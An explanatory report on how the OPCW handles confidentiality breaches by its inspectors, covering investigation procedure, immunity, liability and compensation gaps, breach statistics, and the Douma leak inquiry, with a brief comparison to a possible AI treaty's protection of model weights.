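# Confidentiality breaches by international inspectors: investigation, immunity and compensation

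## What inspectors learn and who is harmed when it leaks

A verification body is an international organisation that uses inspections and declarations to check whether states comply with a treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is the verification body of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons since 1997. OPCW inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical factories, where they learn things that the owners keep from competitors or foreign governments. Sometimes this information leaks, and separate rules then govern who investigates, whether anyone can face a court and, in the least detail, who compensates the firm or state that lost something.

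The Conference of the States Parties makes the OPCW's rules, and every state bound by the treaty (a State Party) has a seat in it. A smaller Executive Council supervises the work between the Conference's sessions. The Secretariat is the permanent staff, including inspectors, and is led by a Director-General. A Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five world regions, exists to settle disputes about leaks. The treaty's rules on secrets are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). The longer Policy on Confidentiality gives the details; the Conference adopted it in 1997, and the OPCW (2017) last revised it twenty years later.

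### Inside a chemical plant

The OPCW has to inspect factories because many chemicals have both civil and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes and also a precursor of mustard gas. A state could make it openly for ink and divert part of the output. To rule that out, inspectors have to compare what a plant made with where it went. The records that show this also show the firm's customers, volumes and suppliers.

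Inspectors start with declarations, the figures that each State Party collects from its firms every year and sends to the OPCW in The Hague. Three lists, called Schedules, sort the chemicals roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Nerve and blister agents are on Schedule 1, and chemicals that industry handles in bulk are on Schedule 3. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals also report, since their equipment could make more dangerous ones. In Britain about 350 organisations supply information each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The country received five OPCW inspections in 2025, three at industrial sites. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the Secretariat routinely passes the declarations to the other States Parties so that each can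 judge whether the rest are complying.

An imaginary British plant makes 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, in a class where plants can be inspected if they make more than 10 tonnes. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for firms, describes what happens in an inspection. The plant gets at least 48 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors arrive with government escorts, having studied earlier declarations and inspection reports, as the American Chemical Society describes. Managers brief them for up to three hours. The team then walks through production units, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment, and usually the first-aid room. The inspection can last 96 hours.

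The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (Verification Annex), published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the treaty's rules for inspections. It allows inspectors to interview staff, read any records they consider relevant, have photographs taken and ask for samples.

The desk work at the end is probably the most revealing part. The team draws up a mass balance, which checks that opening stock plus everything made or bought equals everything used, sold, wasted or lost, plus closing stock. If the plant began the year with 4 tonnes, made 60 and ended with 6, the records should account for the other 58 tonnes. To trace them, the inspectors go through production logs, invoices, delivery notes and export records for the past three years.

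A firm can withhold some information through what is called managed access. It may shroud equipment, clear papers off desks, log off computers or let the inspectors pick a few documents at random from a larger set. The UK government advises firms to use these methods sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. A British firm that does not allow sufficient access can be prosecuted.

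### What leaves the site, and how the OPCW grades it

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team writes up its preliminary findings and lists every sample, copy and other item it plans to take away. The team leader signs the document, and a representative of the inspected state countersigns it. In Britain, government escorts then check that the inspectors have erased their computer drives and are taking nothing without the plant's consent. The report itself does contain some secrets. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015), for plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, have spaces for the type of reaction, a description of the process and the equipment. Samples that the team cannot analyse on site may also go abroad, to at least two outside laboratories.

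Escorts cannot make inspectors forget what they have seen, so the Confidentiality Annex permanently forbids staff to disclose confidential information, even after they leave. Each staff member also signs a secrecy agreement, but it expires five years after their employment ends. The difference could matter because the signed agreement is one of the documents that the Director-General is supposed to review for possible use in legal action.

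The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels, according to the damage that a leak could do.

| Level | Expected effect of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW RESTRICTED | Prejudice to the treaty's credibility, or to the interests of a state, firm or person | General reports on verification results; routine confidential letters between states and the Secretariat |
| OPCW PROTECTED | Substantial damage to the same interests | Unpublished information about production processes; inspection reports |
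| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis; process flow diagrams; lists of customers with the quantities each bought |

A state chooses the confidentiality level for the information it provides, so an annual declaration can carry any of the three levels. If an inspector comes across something sensitive that nobody has labelled, it counts as Highly Protected until the state decides otherwise. The level determines how carefully people must handle a document but not who may read it, and even a Highly Protected declaration goes to the other States Parties. However, the OPCW's Policy allows the most sensitive plant documents to stay at the plant, where inspectors read them and hand them back. This limits what a thief could find in The Hague, but a dishonest inspector could still remember and disclose what he read.

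### Who loses

If one of the inspectors later sells what he learned at the thiodiglycol plant, such as the reaction conditions and the customer list, to a rival firm abroad, the most obvious loss is to the plant's owner. The rival can copy the process or offer the customers a lower price. The owner's state may lose tax revenue and jobs, as well as military secrets if the site also did defence work.

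A leak damages trust in the OPCW. Inspections depend largely on cooperation, and a plant manager who has heard about the leak will cover up more equipment and volunteer less information. Other States Parties are also harmed, because they rely on the inspections for their own security and have their own files in The Hague. They could also be the source of the leak, since the declarations circulate widely. The inspector could lose his job and perhaps his liberty, as could an innocent colleague who falls under suspicion. The risk to innocent colleagues is one reason the OPCW keeps its investigations confidential.

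### Discipline, courts, disputes and compensation

Four different things can happen once an investigation has found a breach, and none of them brings the others with it.

The Director-General can discipline the inspector, even after he has left the OPCW, but the penalties do not help the plant's owner. A former inspector can receive a written censure, be banned from future employment at the OPCW, and lose financial entitlements such as money from the staff provident fund.

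Separately, the inspector can face proceedings in a national court if immunity does not protect him. A prosecutor might charge him, and a conviction would punish him. The owner might also sue him, and a civil judgment could in principle compensate for the loss, but one person's savings are unlikely to cover the value of a chemical process.

The owner's government may also have a dispute with the OPCW itself, for instance over whether the Secretariat was careless. The dispute can go to the Confidentiality Commission, which tries to mediate and, if that fails, makes non-binding recommendations.

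The Policy has no procedure for compensating the owner. The Conference listed discipline, national legal proceedings, reform of the confidentiality rules, and action where a state appears responsible as possible responses to a proven breach. The Policy mentions compensation only later, among the matters that it does not prescribe and that states may deal with themselves or in agreements with the OPCW. A leak could therefore be properly investigated, and the person responsible dismissed and imprisoned, without the owner being paid for the loss.

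### Immunity, waiver and liability

Three legal terms decide how far any of this can go.

Immunity protects an organisation or its staff from being sued or prosecuted in national courts. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the United Nations on the independence of judges, gave an interview to a legal magazine about Malaysian courts. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* recounts that companies and individuals then sued him for damages, claiming that the article was defamatory. The International Court of Justice (1999) advised, by fourteen votes to one, that he was immune because he had spoken in the course of his UN mission. The judges expressly did not consider whether his words were appropriate, and immunity stops a case before a court reaches that question.

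Waiver is a decision by the organisation to lift the immunity. If the Director-General expressly states that the thiodiglycol inspector no longer has immunity for the sale, a prosecutor can charge him. The Verification Annex requires a waiver to be express, so silence is not enough. The Policy reserves waiver for serious breaches in which the investigation has established one person's responsibility and somebody has suffered damage.

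Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. If an organisation's van backs into a factory gate, the organisation may well owe the factory a new gate and yet be immune if the factory sues in the local court. The International Court of Justice distinguished immunity from compensation in the Cumaraswamy case. It said that the UN may have to answer for damage its agents do, but that claimants must use the settlement procedures the UN itself provides. A firm with such a claim at least has somewhere to take it. A firm harmed by a leak from OPCW staff is worse off, because the Confidentiality Annex excludes the organisation's liability for such leaks altogether.

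### Why the firm depends on its government

Under the OPCW's rules, the Director-General must weigh the damage that disclosure could do to a commercial firm when deciding whether information is confidential. But firms are not parties to the treaty, which is an agreement among states that places duties on them and on the organisation they set up.

A firm has fewer rights than a state at each stage. If a State Party alleges a breach, the Director-General has to investigate. If a firm that owns a thiodiglycol plant makes the same allegation, he has to act only if he judges there is sufficient indication of a violation. During the investigation he may consult industry representatives, but only those a state has nominated. If the report is unsatisfactory, the state that asked for the investigation can ask the Confidentiality Commission to take the case, but the firm cannot.

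So the owner has to persuade its own government to act. Governments do take up their firms' claims, a practice lawyers call diplomatic protection, but a foreign ministry may not want a public quarrel with an organisation whose inspections it values, or with the state where the rival firm is based. It may also think the loss too small to pursue. The owner had little choice about the risk, because its government would have prosecuted it for keeping the inspectors out.

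Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, unauthorised disclosure in the UK of information obtained under the Act is a crime, with some exceptions. This may deter leaks, but the offence is grounds for punishing the offender, whereas the owner of the leaked information wants compensation.

### The same question for AI

A treaty on artificial intelligence would raise the same problem for model weights and training data. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and training data are the text, images, code and other material it learns from. A verification body that had to check how a company trained its models, or how large they were, might need some access to both. A leak could do much more harm than one from a chemical plant, because a rival that stole a flow diagram would still have to build the plant, but one that stole weights would need only the computers to run them.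 If weights leaked from the verification body, would the company that made them be compensated by the inspector, the body, the company's own government, the states that set the body up, or nobody?

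## How the OPCW investigates a breach

Suppose the owner of the thiodiglycol plant finds that a foreign rival is approaching its customers one by one, largest first, with offers that match the quantities each of them buys. OPCW inspectors read those figures during their visit, and the owner suspects that one of them sold the list. Part IX of the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality governs what happens next, and its first section covers the process from the opening of an investigation to the penalties. The treaty has only a few lines on the subject. Paragraph 18 of its Confidentiality Annex requires the Director-General to set up the procedures, taking into account recommendations that the Conference has approved.

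### Breaches and violations

Any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, government or private body is a breach of confidentiality, whatever the motive or outcome. An inspector who sells a customer list commits a breach, and so does one who emails it to the wrong address, even if the recipient deletes it at once.

Someone violates the handling rules if they ignore the procedures for handling, protecting or releasing confidential information and so create a clear risk that an outsider will see it, even if nothing is disclosed. For example, an inspector who leaves a confidential list on a train has violated the rules even if he finds it on the seat an hour later and nobody has looked at it.

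The Policy acknowledges that breaches and violations overlap a good deal in practice, but a violation is probably easier for an investigator to prove. The rival firm is unlikely to explain how it got the list, but there may be a record in The Hague of an inspector copying it without permission.

### Opening the investigation

The Director-General must promptly start an investigation if a State Party alleges a breach, even if he doubts the allegation. Under paragraph 19 of the Annex, he must also do so if he judges that there is "sufficient indication" that someone has violated a duty to protect confidential information.

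The Policy defines "sufficient indication" as facts that someone can articulate and that support a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred. The rule covers contractors, authorised outsiders and officials of States Parties as well as inspectors.

The next paragraph of the Policy seems to set a lower threshold than reasonable belief. The Director-General is to investigate if he becomes aware of a reasonable possibility of unauthorised disclosure that could, for instance, harm a firm or give one firm an advantage over others. The Policy does not reconcile the two standards, which probably leaves him free to decide whether to investigate a complaint that comes directly from a firm.

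A State Party's allegation should be in writing. If possible, it should also describe the information, when and where the breach happened, and any actual or potential damage. None of these details is required, so a government can force an investigation with little evidence. That seems right, since the victim of a leak often knows only that someone else has its secrets. But a government could also use an allegation to make trouble for an inspector it dislikes.

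Once the Director-General decides to go ahead, he should immediately notify in writing the States Parties and staff members involved, including the suspect.

### The preliminary review

The investigation starts with a review of the circumstances and any evidence that came with the allegation. The Director-General considers whether there is a prima facie case, meaning that the evidence, if accurate, would allow a reasonable person to find a violation. He does not have to decide at this stage whether the evidence is accurate.

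A letter from the rival would probably pass this test if it quoted purchase volumes to the tonne, in the same form as the inspection records. Showing only that the rival has found the plant's customers would probably not be enough, because a good salesman could have found them without the inspection records.

If the Director-General finds no prima facie case, he may consult the State Party that complained, or he may close the investigation and report the finding. A government can therefore make him conduct a preliminary review, but it cannot make him go further. Its remedy is to ask for the Confidentiality Commission to take the case.

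If there is a prima facie case and the breach affects a State Party's interests, the Director-General must notify the Executive Council that an investigation is in progress. He may give the Council details only if the affected state agrees. The Council consists of governments, and the affected state may especially want to keep the details from some of them.

### Gathering evidence

The Director-General directs the investigation personally, although a senior member of staff may carry it out for him. He can collect evidence inside the OPCW, interview staff in confidence and examine material that governments send him. He can also ask a State Party to explain how it has handled information from the OPCW and to name the people who received it.

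The plant's owner knows best what the customer list was worth and which details had never left the site. But the owner has no right to explain this to the investigators without a government's nomination.

Staff must supply factual information that bears on both the investigation and their professional duties. The Policy also rules out coercion and requires due process. It leaves open whether a prosecutor could later use a guilty inspector's answers against him. This part of the Policy places no matching duty to answer on people who have left the OPCW, so an inspector who resigns early may be able to stay silent.

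The Director-General depends on governments to investigate outside the OPCW's own offices, because he cannot search the rival firm's files or look for a payment in the inspector's bank account. Paragraph 21 of the Annex obliges States Parties to help him, but only "to the extent possible". Under the Policy, they can share the results of their own investigations, supply evidence, report on court proceedings or estimate the damage, depending on the case. If the rival firm is a large employer in its home country, the government there has some reason to say it can do little.

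The proceedings stay confidential throughout. If the Director-General finds that no breach or violation occurred, his report should clear the accused expressly.

### Interim measures

A prima facie case against a serving staff member leads to restrictions under the staff rules. The OPCW can take him off certain duties, cut his access to information or stop his pay, and it can suspend him if the case looks serious. It should inform the staff member by registered letter, giving the grounds and explaining how to challenge the decision. If a State Party asked for the investigation, the Director-General must tell it what action he has taken.

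The Director-General has less power over States Parties, private persons and companies than over OPCW staff. When the evidence points to a State Party, he can only propose measures for the Executive Council to decide on. When it points to a private person or a company, he may ask the government concerned for help, with the Council's approval if necessary.

The timing of these measures looks like a weakness. The suspect should hear of the investigation as soon as the Director-General decides to open it, but interim measures under the Policy can begin only once there is a prima facie case. A guilty inspector might use the days in between to delete messages or warn his buyer. The OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* include a separate rule on suspension during investigations, which may close the gap. The Director-General could also shorten the gap by doing most of the preliminary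 review before formally deciding to proceed.

### The report

An investigation has no final deadline. If it is still unfinished three months after the decision to proceed, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone who will receive the full final report, except the people under investigation. He has to explain what he has done and what is delaying the investigation. If the obstacles look likely to last, he may close the investigation and ask for the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case.

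He writes the final report in two versions. The full report sets out the facts in detail. It is confidential and goes only to those directly involved, including any accused staff and a State Party that made the allegation. The modified report leaves out confidential information and irrelevant personal details, and any State Party may ask for it.

The modified version could contain little detail. In its general report on 2021, the OPCW (2022) listed eight countries that had declared chemical weapons but called one only "a State Party" because that country had asked for its name to be highly protected. A government whose confidential information has been disclosed might want at least as much discretion.

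Under these rules, the inspector accused of selling the customer list is entitled to read the full report, but the plant's owner has no clear entitlement to either version. A representative whom the government nominated might count as directly involved, but the Policy does not settle the point. Otherwise the owner has to rely on its government, which may not be free to pass on a classified document. The full report would probably be the best evidence in any lawsuit for compensation, because it should identify the source of the leak and assess the damage.

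### How serious was it?

A report that finds a breach should also assess how severe it was, using four factors:

- whether the person acted deliberately, by accident or through negligence;
- whether the breach violated the Policy, the directives under it or a specific agreement, such as a staff secrecy agreement or the agreement on how the OPCW inspects a particular plant;
- how much actual or potential damage it did to anyone concerned;
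- how much private advantage somebody gained from the disclosure or from misusing the information.

The sale of the customer list would be serious by every criterion. The misaddressed email would still be a breach, but it would be an accident that gave nobody an advantage, and it would do little damage if the recipient really did delete it.

The damage factor is the most relevant to who pays compensation, but the Policy has no method for calculating the loss. The assessment helps the Director-General choose a penalty and decide whether the case is serious enough for a court. Even if he concluded that the leak had cost the owner 20 million euros, no step in the procedure would award the owner any of that money.

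### What can follow

For serving staff, the Director-General must apply disciplinary measures that reflect the severity of the breach and the person's share of the responsibility. The staff rules provide for summary dismissal for serious misconduct, and set up a Joint Disciplinary Committee, an Appeals Council and a route to an administrative tribunal. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) mentions defending cases before the tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, so a disciplined inspector can eventually take the case to outside judges.

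The Director-General can impose the three sanctions available against former staff (censure, a bar on re-employment and loss of entitlements) without first asking the Joint Disciplinary Committee for a recommendation. Censure or a bar on re-employment would have little effect on someone who has retired, so loss of entitlements is the only serious sanction in that case.

Even that threat may have weakened. The Policy's only example of a financial entitlement is the Provident Fund, the OPCW's own retirement savings scheme. The OPCW arranged to join the United Nations pension fund from January 2025, and its staff rules now deal with the Provident Fund under transitional measures. It is unclear how far the Director-General's power over entitlements extends to a pension that another organisation manages. The Policy also does not require that money forfeited by a former inspector go to the firm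 he harmed.

A breach can also lead to proceedings in national courts. If the suspect is a staff member, the Director-General may first have to waive the suspect's immunity. A rival firm has no immunity, and if an investigation finds that a company in a State Party appears to have gained from a breach, that state may have to take appropriate legal action. This could be the plant owner's most promising route to compensation, because the rival is likely to have far more money than the inspector. But the state decides what action is appropriate, and the Policy does not require it to obtain compensation for anyone.

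At the end of 2024, four countries were outside the treaty and had no obligations to the OPCW: Israel, North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan. If the person responsible for a breach is in one of these countries, the Director-General may ask the Executive Council or the Conference for authority to consult its government.

If a State Party appears responsible, it must help resolve the matter, explain how it handled the information and take legal action as appropriate. The Director-General cannot penalise a government, but he may ask the Executive Council to take further action. If a breach involves only the interests and actions of States Parties, he informs them of the result.

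Finally, the report should contain concrete proposals for preventing another leak. The Director-General can change the Secretariat's working procedures by directive and must do so without delay if the investigation shows a need. Changes to the Policy itself go to the next meeting of the Conference.

### The Director-General as investigator and judge

The Director-General opens the investigation, directs it, decides whether there is a case, writes the report and chooses the penalty. He also has primary responsibility for protecting confidential information. If a customer list leaked because too many people in The Hague had access to it, he would be reporting on his own management.

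One good reason for the arrangement is speed. The Confidentiality Commission normally meets once a year, while the Director-General can cut off a suspect's access on the day he finds a prima facie case. He also has authority over the staff, so an outside investigator would still need his cooperation to interview people and open files.

Secrecy is probably the stronger reason, because each additional investigator is another person who sees confidential information such as a customer list. A government whose secret has just leaked may well prefer an inquiry by a few people who already have clearance to a more independent one that would reveal the secret to others.

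Paragraph 22 of the Annex, which excludes the OPCW's liability, may also make the Director-General slightly more honest about breaches. If the OPCW had to pay compensation for leaks, it would have a financial reason not to find any. As it is not liable, it loses no money by admitting that an inspector sold a secret, although it does lose some of the trust on which inspections depend.

The checks on the Director-General are weak. The Executive Council learns that an investigation exists but has no part in judging the evidence. The Office of Internal Oversight audits the confidentiality system, and the Policy keeps it separate from the units that run that system, but it is less separate from the Director-General. According to the OPCW's report for 2024, he approved the office's strategic plan, and its findings on staff misconduct go to him for a decision. The Policy's investigation procedure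 also has no rule for cases in which he is a suspect.

The Director-General also has more to fear from an appeal if he is severe than if he is lenient. An inspector who is punished too harshly can go to a tribunal. A government that finds the punishment too lenient can go to the Confidentiality Commission, but its recommendations do not bind him, and the firm can do nothing.

The Director-General could keep his emergency powers while somebody outside his chain of command did the fact-finding. The investigator would need security clearance and the authority to question staff, and the affected state could have a say in the choice. The OPCW already has a roster of external investigators, which it expanded in 2024 so that it could handle formal complaints impartially. For breaches of confidentiality, however, the only delegate mentioned in the Policy is a senior member of staff.

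### The published record

The Director-General must report to the Conference each year on confidentiality. The report should cover breaches and alleged breaches, the investigations into them, the action he took and any reported loss of confidential information. The OPCW's performance reports count the "confidentiality-related incidents" that became breaches each year and compare the total with a target. The OPCW (2023) gave the figures for 2020 and 2021, and *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) contains those for the later years.

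| Year | Target | Breaches | Share in the highest impact band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25 | 19 | 0% |
| 2021 | 20 | 10 | 0% |
| 2022 | 15 or fewer | 14 | 0% |
| 2023 | 15 or fewer | 26 | 4% |
| 2024 | 14 or fewer | 23 | 4% |

That makes 92 breaches in five years. The percentages imply one breach of the highest impact in 2023 and another in 2024. The performance reports do not describe either breach or indicate whether a firm lost anything.

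The low figure for 2021 may be partly due to the pandemic, which sharply reduced inspections. The OPCW inspected only 80 industrial sites that year. The rise in 2023 is harder to explain.

Some of the breaches were probably the fault of governments. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 separately counts errors by States Parties in handling confidential information, which fell from 25 in 2023 to 10 in 2024 after training for national officials. The performance report mentions the same training beside its figure for breaches, and says it reduced the number of times governments sent confidential information to the Secretariat insecurely.

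It is not clear whether the breaches in the table include these errors. If they include all of them, breaches with other causes rose from 1 in 2023 to 13 in 2024. If the two counts are entirely separate, the combined total fell from 51 to 33. The comment in the performance report suggests at least some overlap.

The totals do not show how many cases began with an allegation by a State Party, how many passed the prima facie test or how many people the OPCW punished. The OPCW reported more than 25 investigations for 2021, but that number combines potential breaches with cyber and other security incidents. In 2024 the Office of Internal Oversight, which looks into staff misconduct, closed one investigation into alleged unsatisfactory conduct and began another about financial rules, so few, if any, of that year's 23 breaches seem to have become misconduct cases there. Perhaps most were minor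 slips that a warning could settle. Unusually, the OPCW published the findings of its inquiry into leaked documents about Douma, in Syria.

Using the number of breaches as a target also creates a problem. The Office of Confidentiality and Security trains staff, investigates incidents and is judged on how few of them turn into breaches, so it has a reason to leave a doubtful case classified as an incident. Breaches were well over target in 2023 and 2024, so the office has at least been willing to report figures that made it look bad.

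## The Douma leak, 2019 to 2025

The OPCW's best-documented breach investigation concerned evidence from a war. In April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in what looked like a chemical attack. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syria that month. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which had to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The mission's final report, released on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that they had been used, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas.

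Much of the later argument has been about two yellow gas cylinders. One lay on a bed, apparently after crashing through the roof, and the other on a balcony beside a hole into the room below. The rebels had no aircraft, so cylinders dropped from the air would implicate the Syrian government or its Russian ally. If someone had carried them in by hand, the rebels might have staged the scene.

On about 13 May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics and activists, published a leaked OPCW document, a 15-page summary of an engineering assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson. Henderson thought it more probable that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand. Two days later the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted out of its headquarters, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right*, an article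 on Al-Bab, a website sharply critical of the inspectors. The formal investigation did not start until July, so in practice the OPCW could remove a suspect well before formally investigating him.

### The inquiry

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened the investigation after finding "sufficient indication" that two former officials had failed to protect confidential information. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls them Inspectors A and B to protect their right to due process. Inspector A was Henderson, and Inspector B was Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had left the OPCW in August 2018, nine months before the document appeared.

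Arias put his Deputy Director-General in charge of the investigation. The deputy told governments that two experienced investigators from outside the organisation had assisted him (OPCW, 2020). Between July 2019 and February 2020 they interviewed 29 people, including current staff, former staff and outsiders. They recorded the formal interviews if the witness agreed, and reviewed emails and other electronic records.

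Neither inspector gave evidence. The OPCW offered to bring both to The Hague at its own expense to read the draft report and comment on it. Henderson did not reply, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered contrary to its procedures. Al-Bab describes Whelan's response as a series of questions and demands about procedure and the scope of the inquiry. The OPCW said both men had a duty to cooperate, but the Policy's section on investigations puts that duty only on staff, and both had left by the time the investigation began. The OPCW may have been relying on its code of conduct, parts of which continue to bind people after they leave.

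The outside investigators made the inquiry somewhat more independent than the Policy requires. But Arias's deputy was in charge of it, and the evidence against Whelan included a letter of complaint Whelan had written to Arias.

### What the investigators found

According to the investigators, Henderson approached companies in July 2018 about a study of the cylinders without proper authorisation, and the leader of the Fact-Finding Mission told him to stop contacting outsiders. In August he engaged professors at a university anyway and, the investigators said, misled the professors into thinking that the OPCW had officially hired them. A month later he obtained written permission from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. He told the official that he would give the university only open-source material.

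Henderson visited the professors twice while on leave and handed them a USB drive that he said contained nothing confidential. A forensic analysis found documents and images on it that were classified as Highly Protected, the OPCW's top level, when he handed it over. He also exchanged drafts with the professors through his personal Gmail account. He showed the finished assessment to at least seven OPCW colleagues who, in the investigators' view, had no need to see it. He admitted distributing it but would not say to whom. He told officials that its publication had surprised him, though he was happy that his information was finally public.

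The published case against Whelan is much thinner. The investigators found that after leaving he kept approaching OPCW staff, including some who had no need to know, to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma. He knew of Henderson's assessment before it was published, although Henderson had finished it after Whelan left. A month before the leak, he had pointed a staff member to an article on the same website. The report does not identify the information he disclosed or the people who received it. The OPCW may have withheld those details, since its rules let it remove confidential material from the version it circulates.

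The investigators did not establish who had leaked the assessment, the question that had started the inquiry. They had insufficient evidence that either man had passed it to the website. Some later coverage was less careful. *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* (Masterson, 2020) attributed the leak to a dissenting inspector.

The OPCW nevertheless called the breaches by both men "deliberate and premeditated" and classed them as serious. Its main reason was that others had used Henderson's document to question the organisation's competence and credibility. That reasoning has a gap, because most of this damage came from the publication on the website, which the investigators could not trace to either inspector. Henderson did make a leak more likely by showing the document to others, but it is harder to see how Whelan's conversations with former colleagues caused the same damage.

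The report does not allege that either man made money, and it contains no estimate of financial loss to anyone. Its remedies are all internal: compulsory confidentiality training, a yearly statement by staff that they know their obligations, a review of the code of conduct, and a comparison of the OPCW's confidentiality rules with those of six other organisations.

Whelan received a formal censure and a lifetime ban on returning to work for the OPCW. The accounts of his case mention no loss of financial entitlements.

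### The inspectors' account

Henderson's version comes largely from written testimony he gave to UN Security Council members in January 2020. *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers* (2020) describes it at length. The Ron Paul Institute reposted that article from The Grayzone, a news site that has campaigned for the inspectors.

He said he had taken part in five deployments to Douma, three of them as leader of a sub-team, and his superiors knew about his study. He told the Director-General's chief of cabinet about it and took the reply, "I don't see why both studies can't be done," as approval. Colleagues with relevant expertise then reviewed his summary. He knew the findings would be unpopular and wanted to hear any objections first.

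The mission's leader refused to accept the assessment in February 2019, so Henderson placed a copy in the OPCW's document archive. The chief of cabinet ordered staff to remove the copy and all traces of it. Henderson says he then raised his concerns with at least six senior officials, asked for a technical discussion with the outside experts the mission had used, and sent a dossier to the Office of Internal Oversight, which rejected it. A manager warned him of consequences if he tried to reach the Director-General directly.

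The OPCW's reason for leaving out Henderson's assessment was that whether the cylinders fell from aircraft bore on who was responsible, which the Fact-Finding Mission was not allowed to decide. Arias told Henderson to take the document to the new Investigation and Identification Team, which could decide that, and the team accepted a copy in March 2019. The Ron Paul Institute objects that the mission's own conclusions also pointed towards the side with aircraft. It adds that Arias called the assessment an internal document by a staff member in May 2019, but the inquiry later treated it as a personal one.

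Whelan's complaint was about toxicology. In June 2018 he and two colleagues consulted German military toxicologists, who thought the victims' symptoms and the way they had died did not fit chlorine. The final report left this out. Whelan (2026) recalls writing to Arias in March 2019 to protest. He says he wanted Arias to know that the investigation had been biased, and was not trying to settle whether a chemical attack had happened. He wrote again in April and offered to fly to the Netherlands to meet. Arias replied in June, reminding him of his secrecy agreement.

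In August Whelan emailed the two colleagues who had been with him in Germany and asked them to help get his concerns to the Director-General. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who told them that Arias's instructions were not to engage with Whelan. Whelan says he learned the same day that he was a suspect in the leak.

Arias rejected the whole account. "Inspectors A and B are not whistleblowers," he told governments in February 2020. He said they had not seen most of the evidence and could not accept that it did not support their views. The mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, and Whelan had left by the end of the first month. The OPCW also says he agreed in writing to the interim report of July 2018.

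Later findings about the attack itself support the OPCW. Masterson reported that Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, and other independent experts had read the leaked documents and concluded that they did not undermine the final report. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team attributed the attack to at least one Syrian air force helicopter. A toxicologist the team consulted considered the symptoms consistent with chlorine at very high concentrations. Maté (2026) argues in *'Highly Protected'* that this toxicologist assessed only selected witness accounts and did not address the Germans' objections. Whoever is right, an inspector can be wrong about the science and still have a fair complaint about how his managers treated his evidence.

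### Syria's questions

The Syrian government, which was accused of the attack, had an interest in discrediting the OPCW's work. In its *Note Verbal* (2020), Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW sent the Secretariat eleven questions about the inquiry, some of which were good.

| Syria's question | The Secretariat's reply |
|---|---|
| Why did the inquiry not deal with the content of the leaked documents? | Its purpose was to find out whether staff had protected confidential information, not to assess that information. |
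| What was the legal basis for using outside investigators, and what would stop them leaking? | The Deputy Director-General led the inquiry. The investigators signed secrecy agreements, had security training and used encrypted laptops, and the OPCW kept the evidence. |
| How could Henderson not be a member of the mission when an OPCW notification of April 2018 listed him? | Only Inspector B was a member, but both men committed breaches. |
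| Why could the mission consult outside engineers when Henderson could not consult professors? | The Secretariat had authorised the mission's experts and protected what it gave them. Henderson had no authorisation and used a private email account. |
| Would the OPCW circulate the outside engineers' reports, with the names removed? | No direct answer. |
| Were the people who leaked the documents still at the OPCW? | No direct answer. |

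The reply on Henderson's membership is weak because it does not explain the notification. But his membership made little difference to the breach, because OPCW staff must protect confidential information whether or not they belong to the team that collected it. The reply on outside investigators describes sensible precautions but does not cite a rule that allows them to be used.

The reply about content is more awkward for the OPCW. At the briefing on the inquiry's results, Arias called the inspectors' conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The inquiry could not support that claim if it did not examine whether the inspectors were right. Arias may have had other grounds, but presenting the claim alongside the results made an inquiry into document handling look like a judgment on the science.

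None of the eleven questions is a request for compensation. Syria asked the OPCW to release more information. It might have complained instead that the OPCW had failed to protect evidence that the mission had gathered largely on Syrian territory.

### Leak or whistleblowing?

The Policy gives a whistleblower little help. Motive does not affect what counts as a breach, so an inspector who exposes misconduct commits one just as a spy does. The Director-General considers intention when assessing severity, but this counts against the whistleblower, who always acts deliberately. The only factor in his favour is that he has usually gained nothing.

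A fairer test would probably look at who received the information, whether the inspector had tried to raise the matter internally, and whether he disclosed more than he needed to. By this test, Henderson's conduct is mixed. If his testimony is accurate, he tried hard to be heard inside the OPCW. But he gave the professors the USB drive because he wanted their help with a study, months before the final report existed. He was not reporting wrongdoing to them, and it is hard to see why they needed Highly Protected files that he had promised not to share. The publication in May 2019 looks more like whistleblowing, but it is not known who was behind it or whether that person had first tried to raise the matter internally.

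According to Maté, the OPCW argued before a tribunal that Whelan's letters to Arias in March and April 2019 were improper because they contained Highly Protected details from the toxicologists. The OPCW could have a reason to object, since a former inspector should not be keeping such details and a letter can pass through several hands before it reaches the Director-General. But if a detailed complaint to the head of the organisation is a breach, a former inspector has almost no permitted way to make one.

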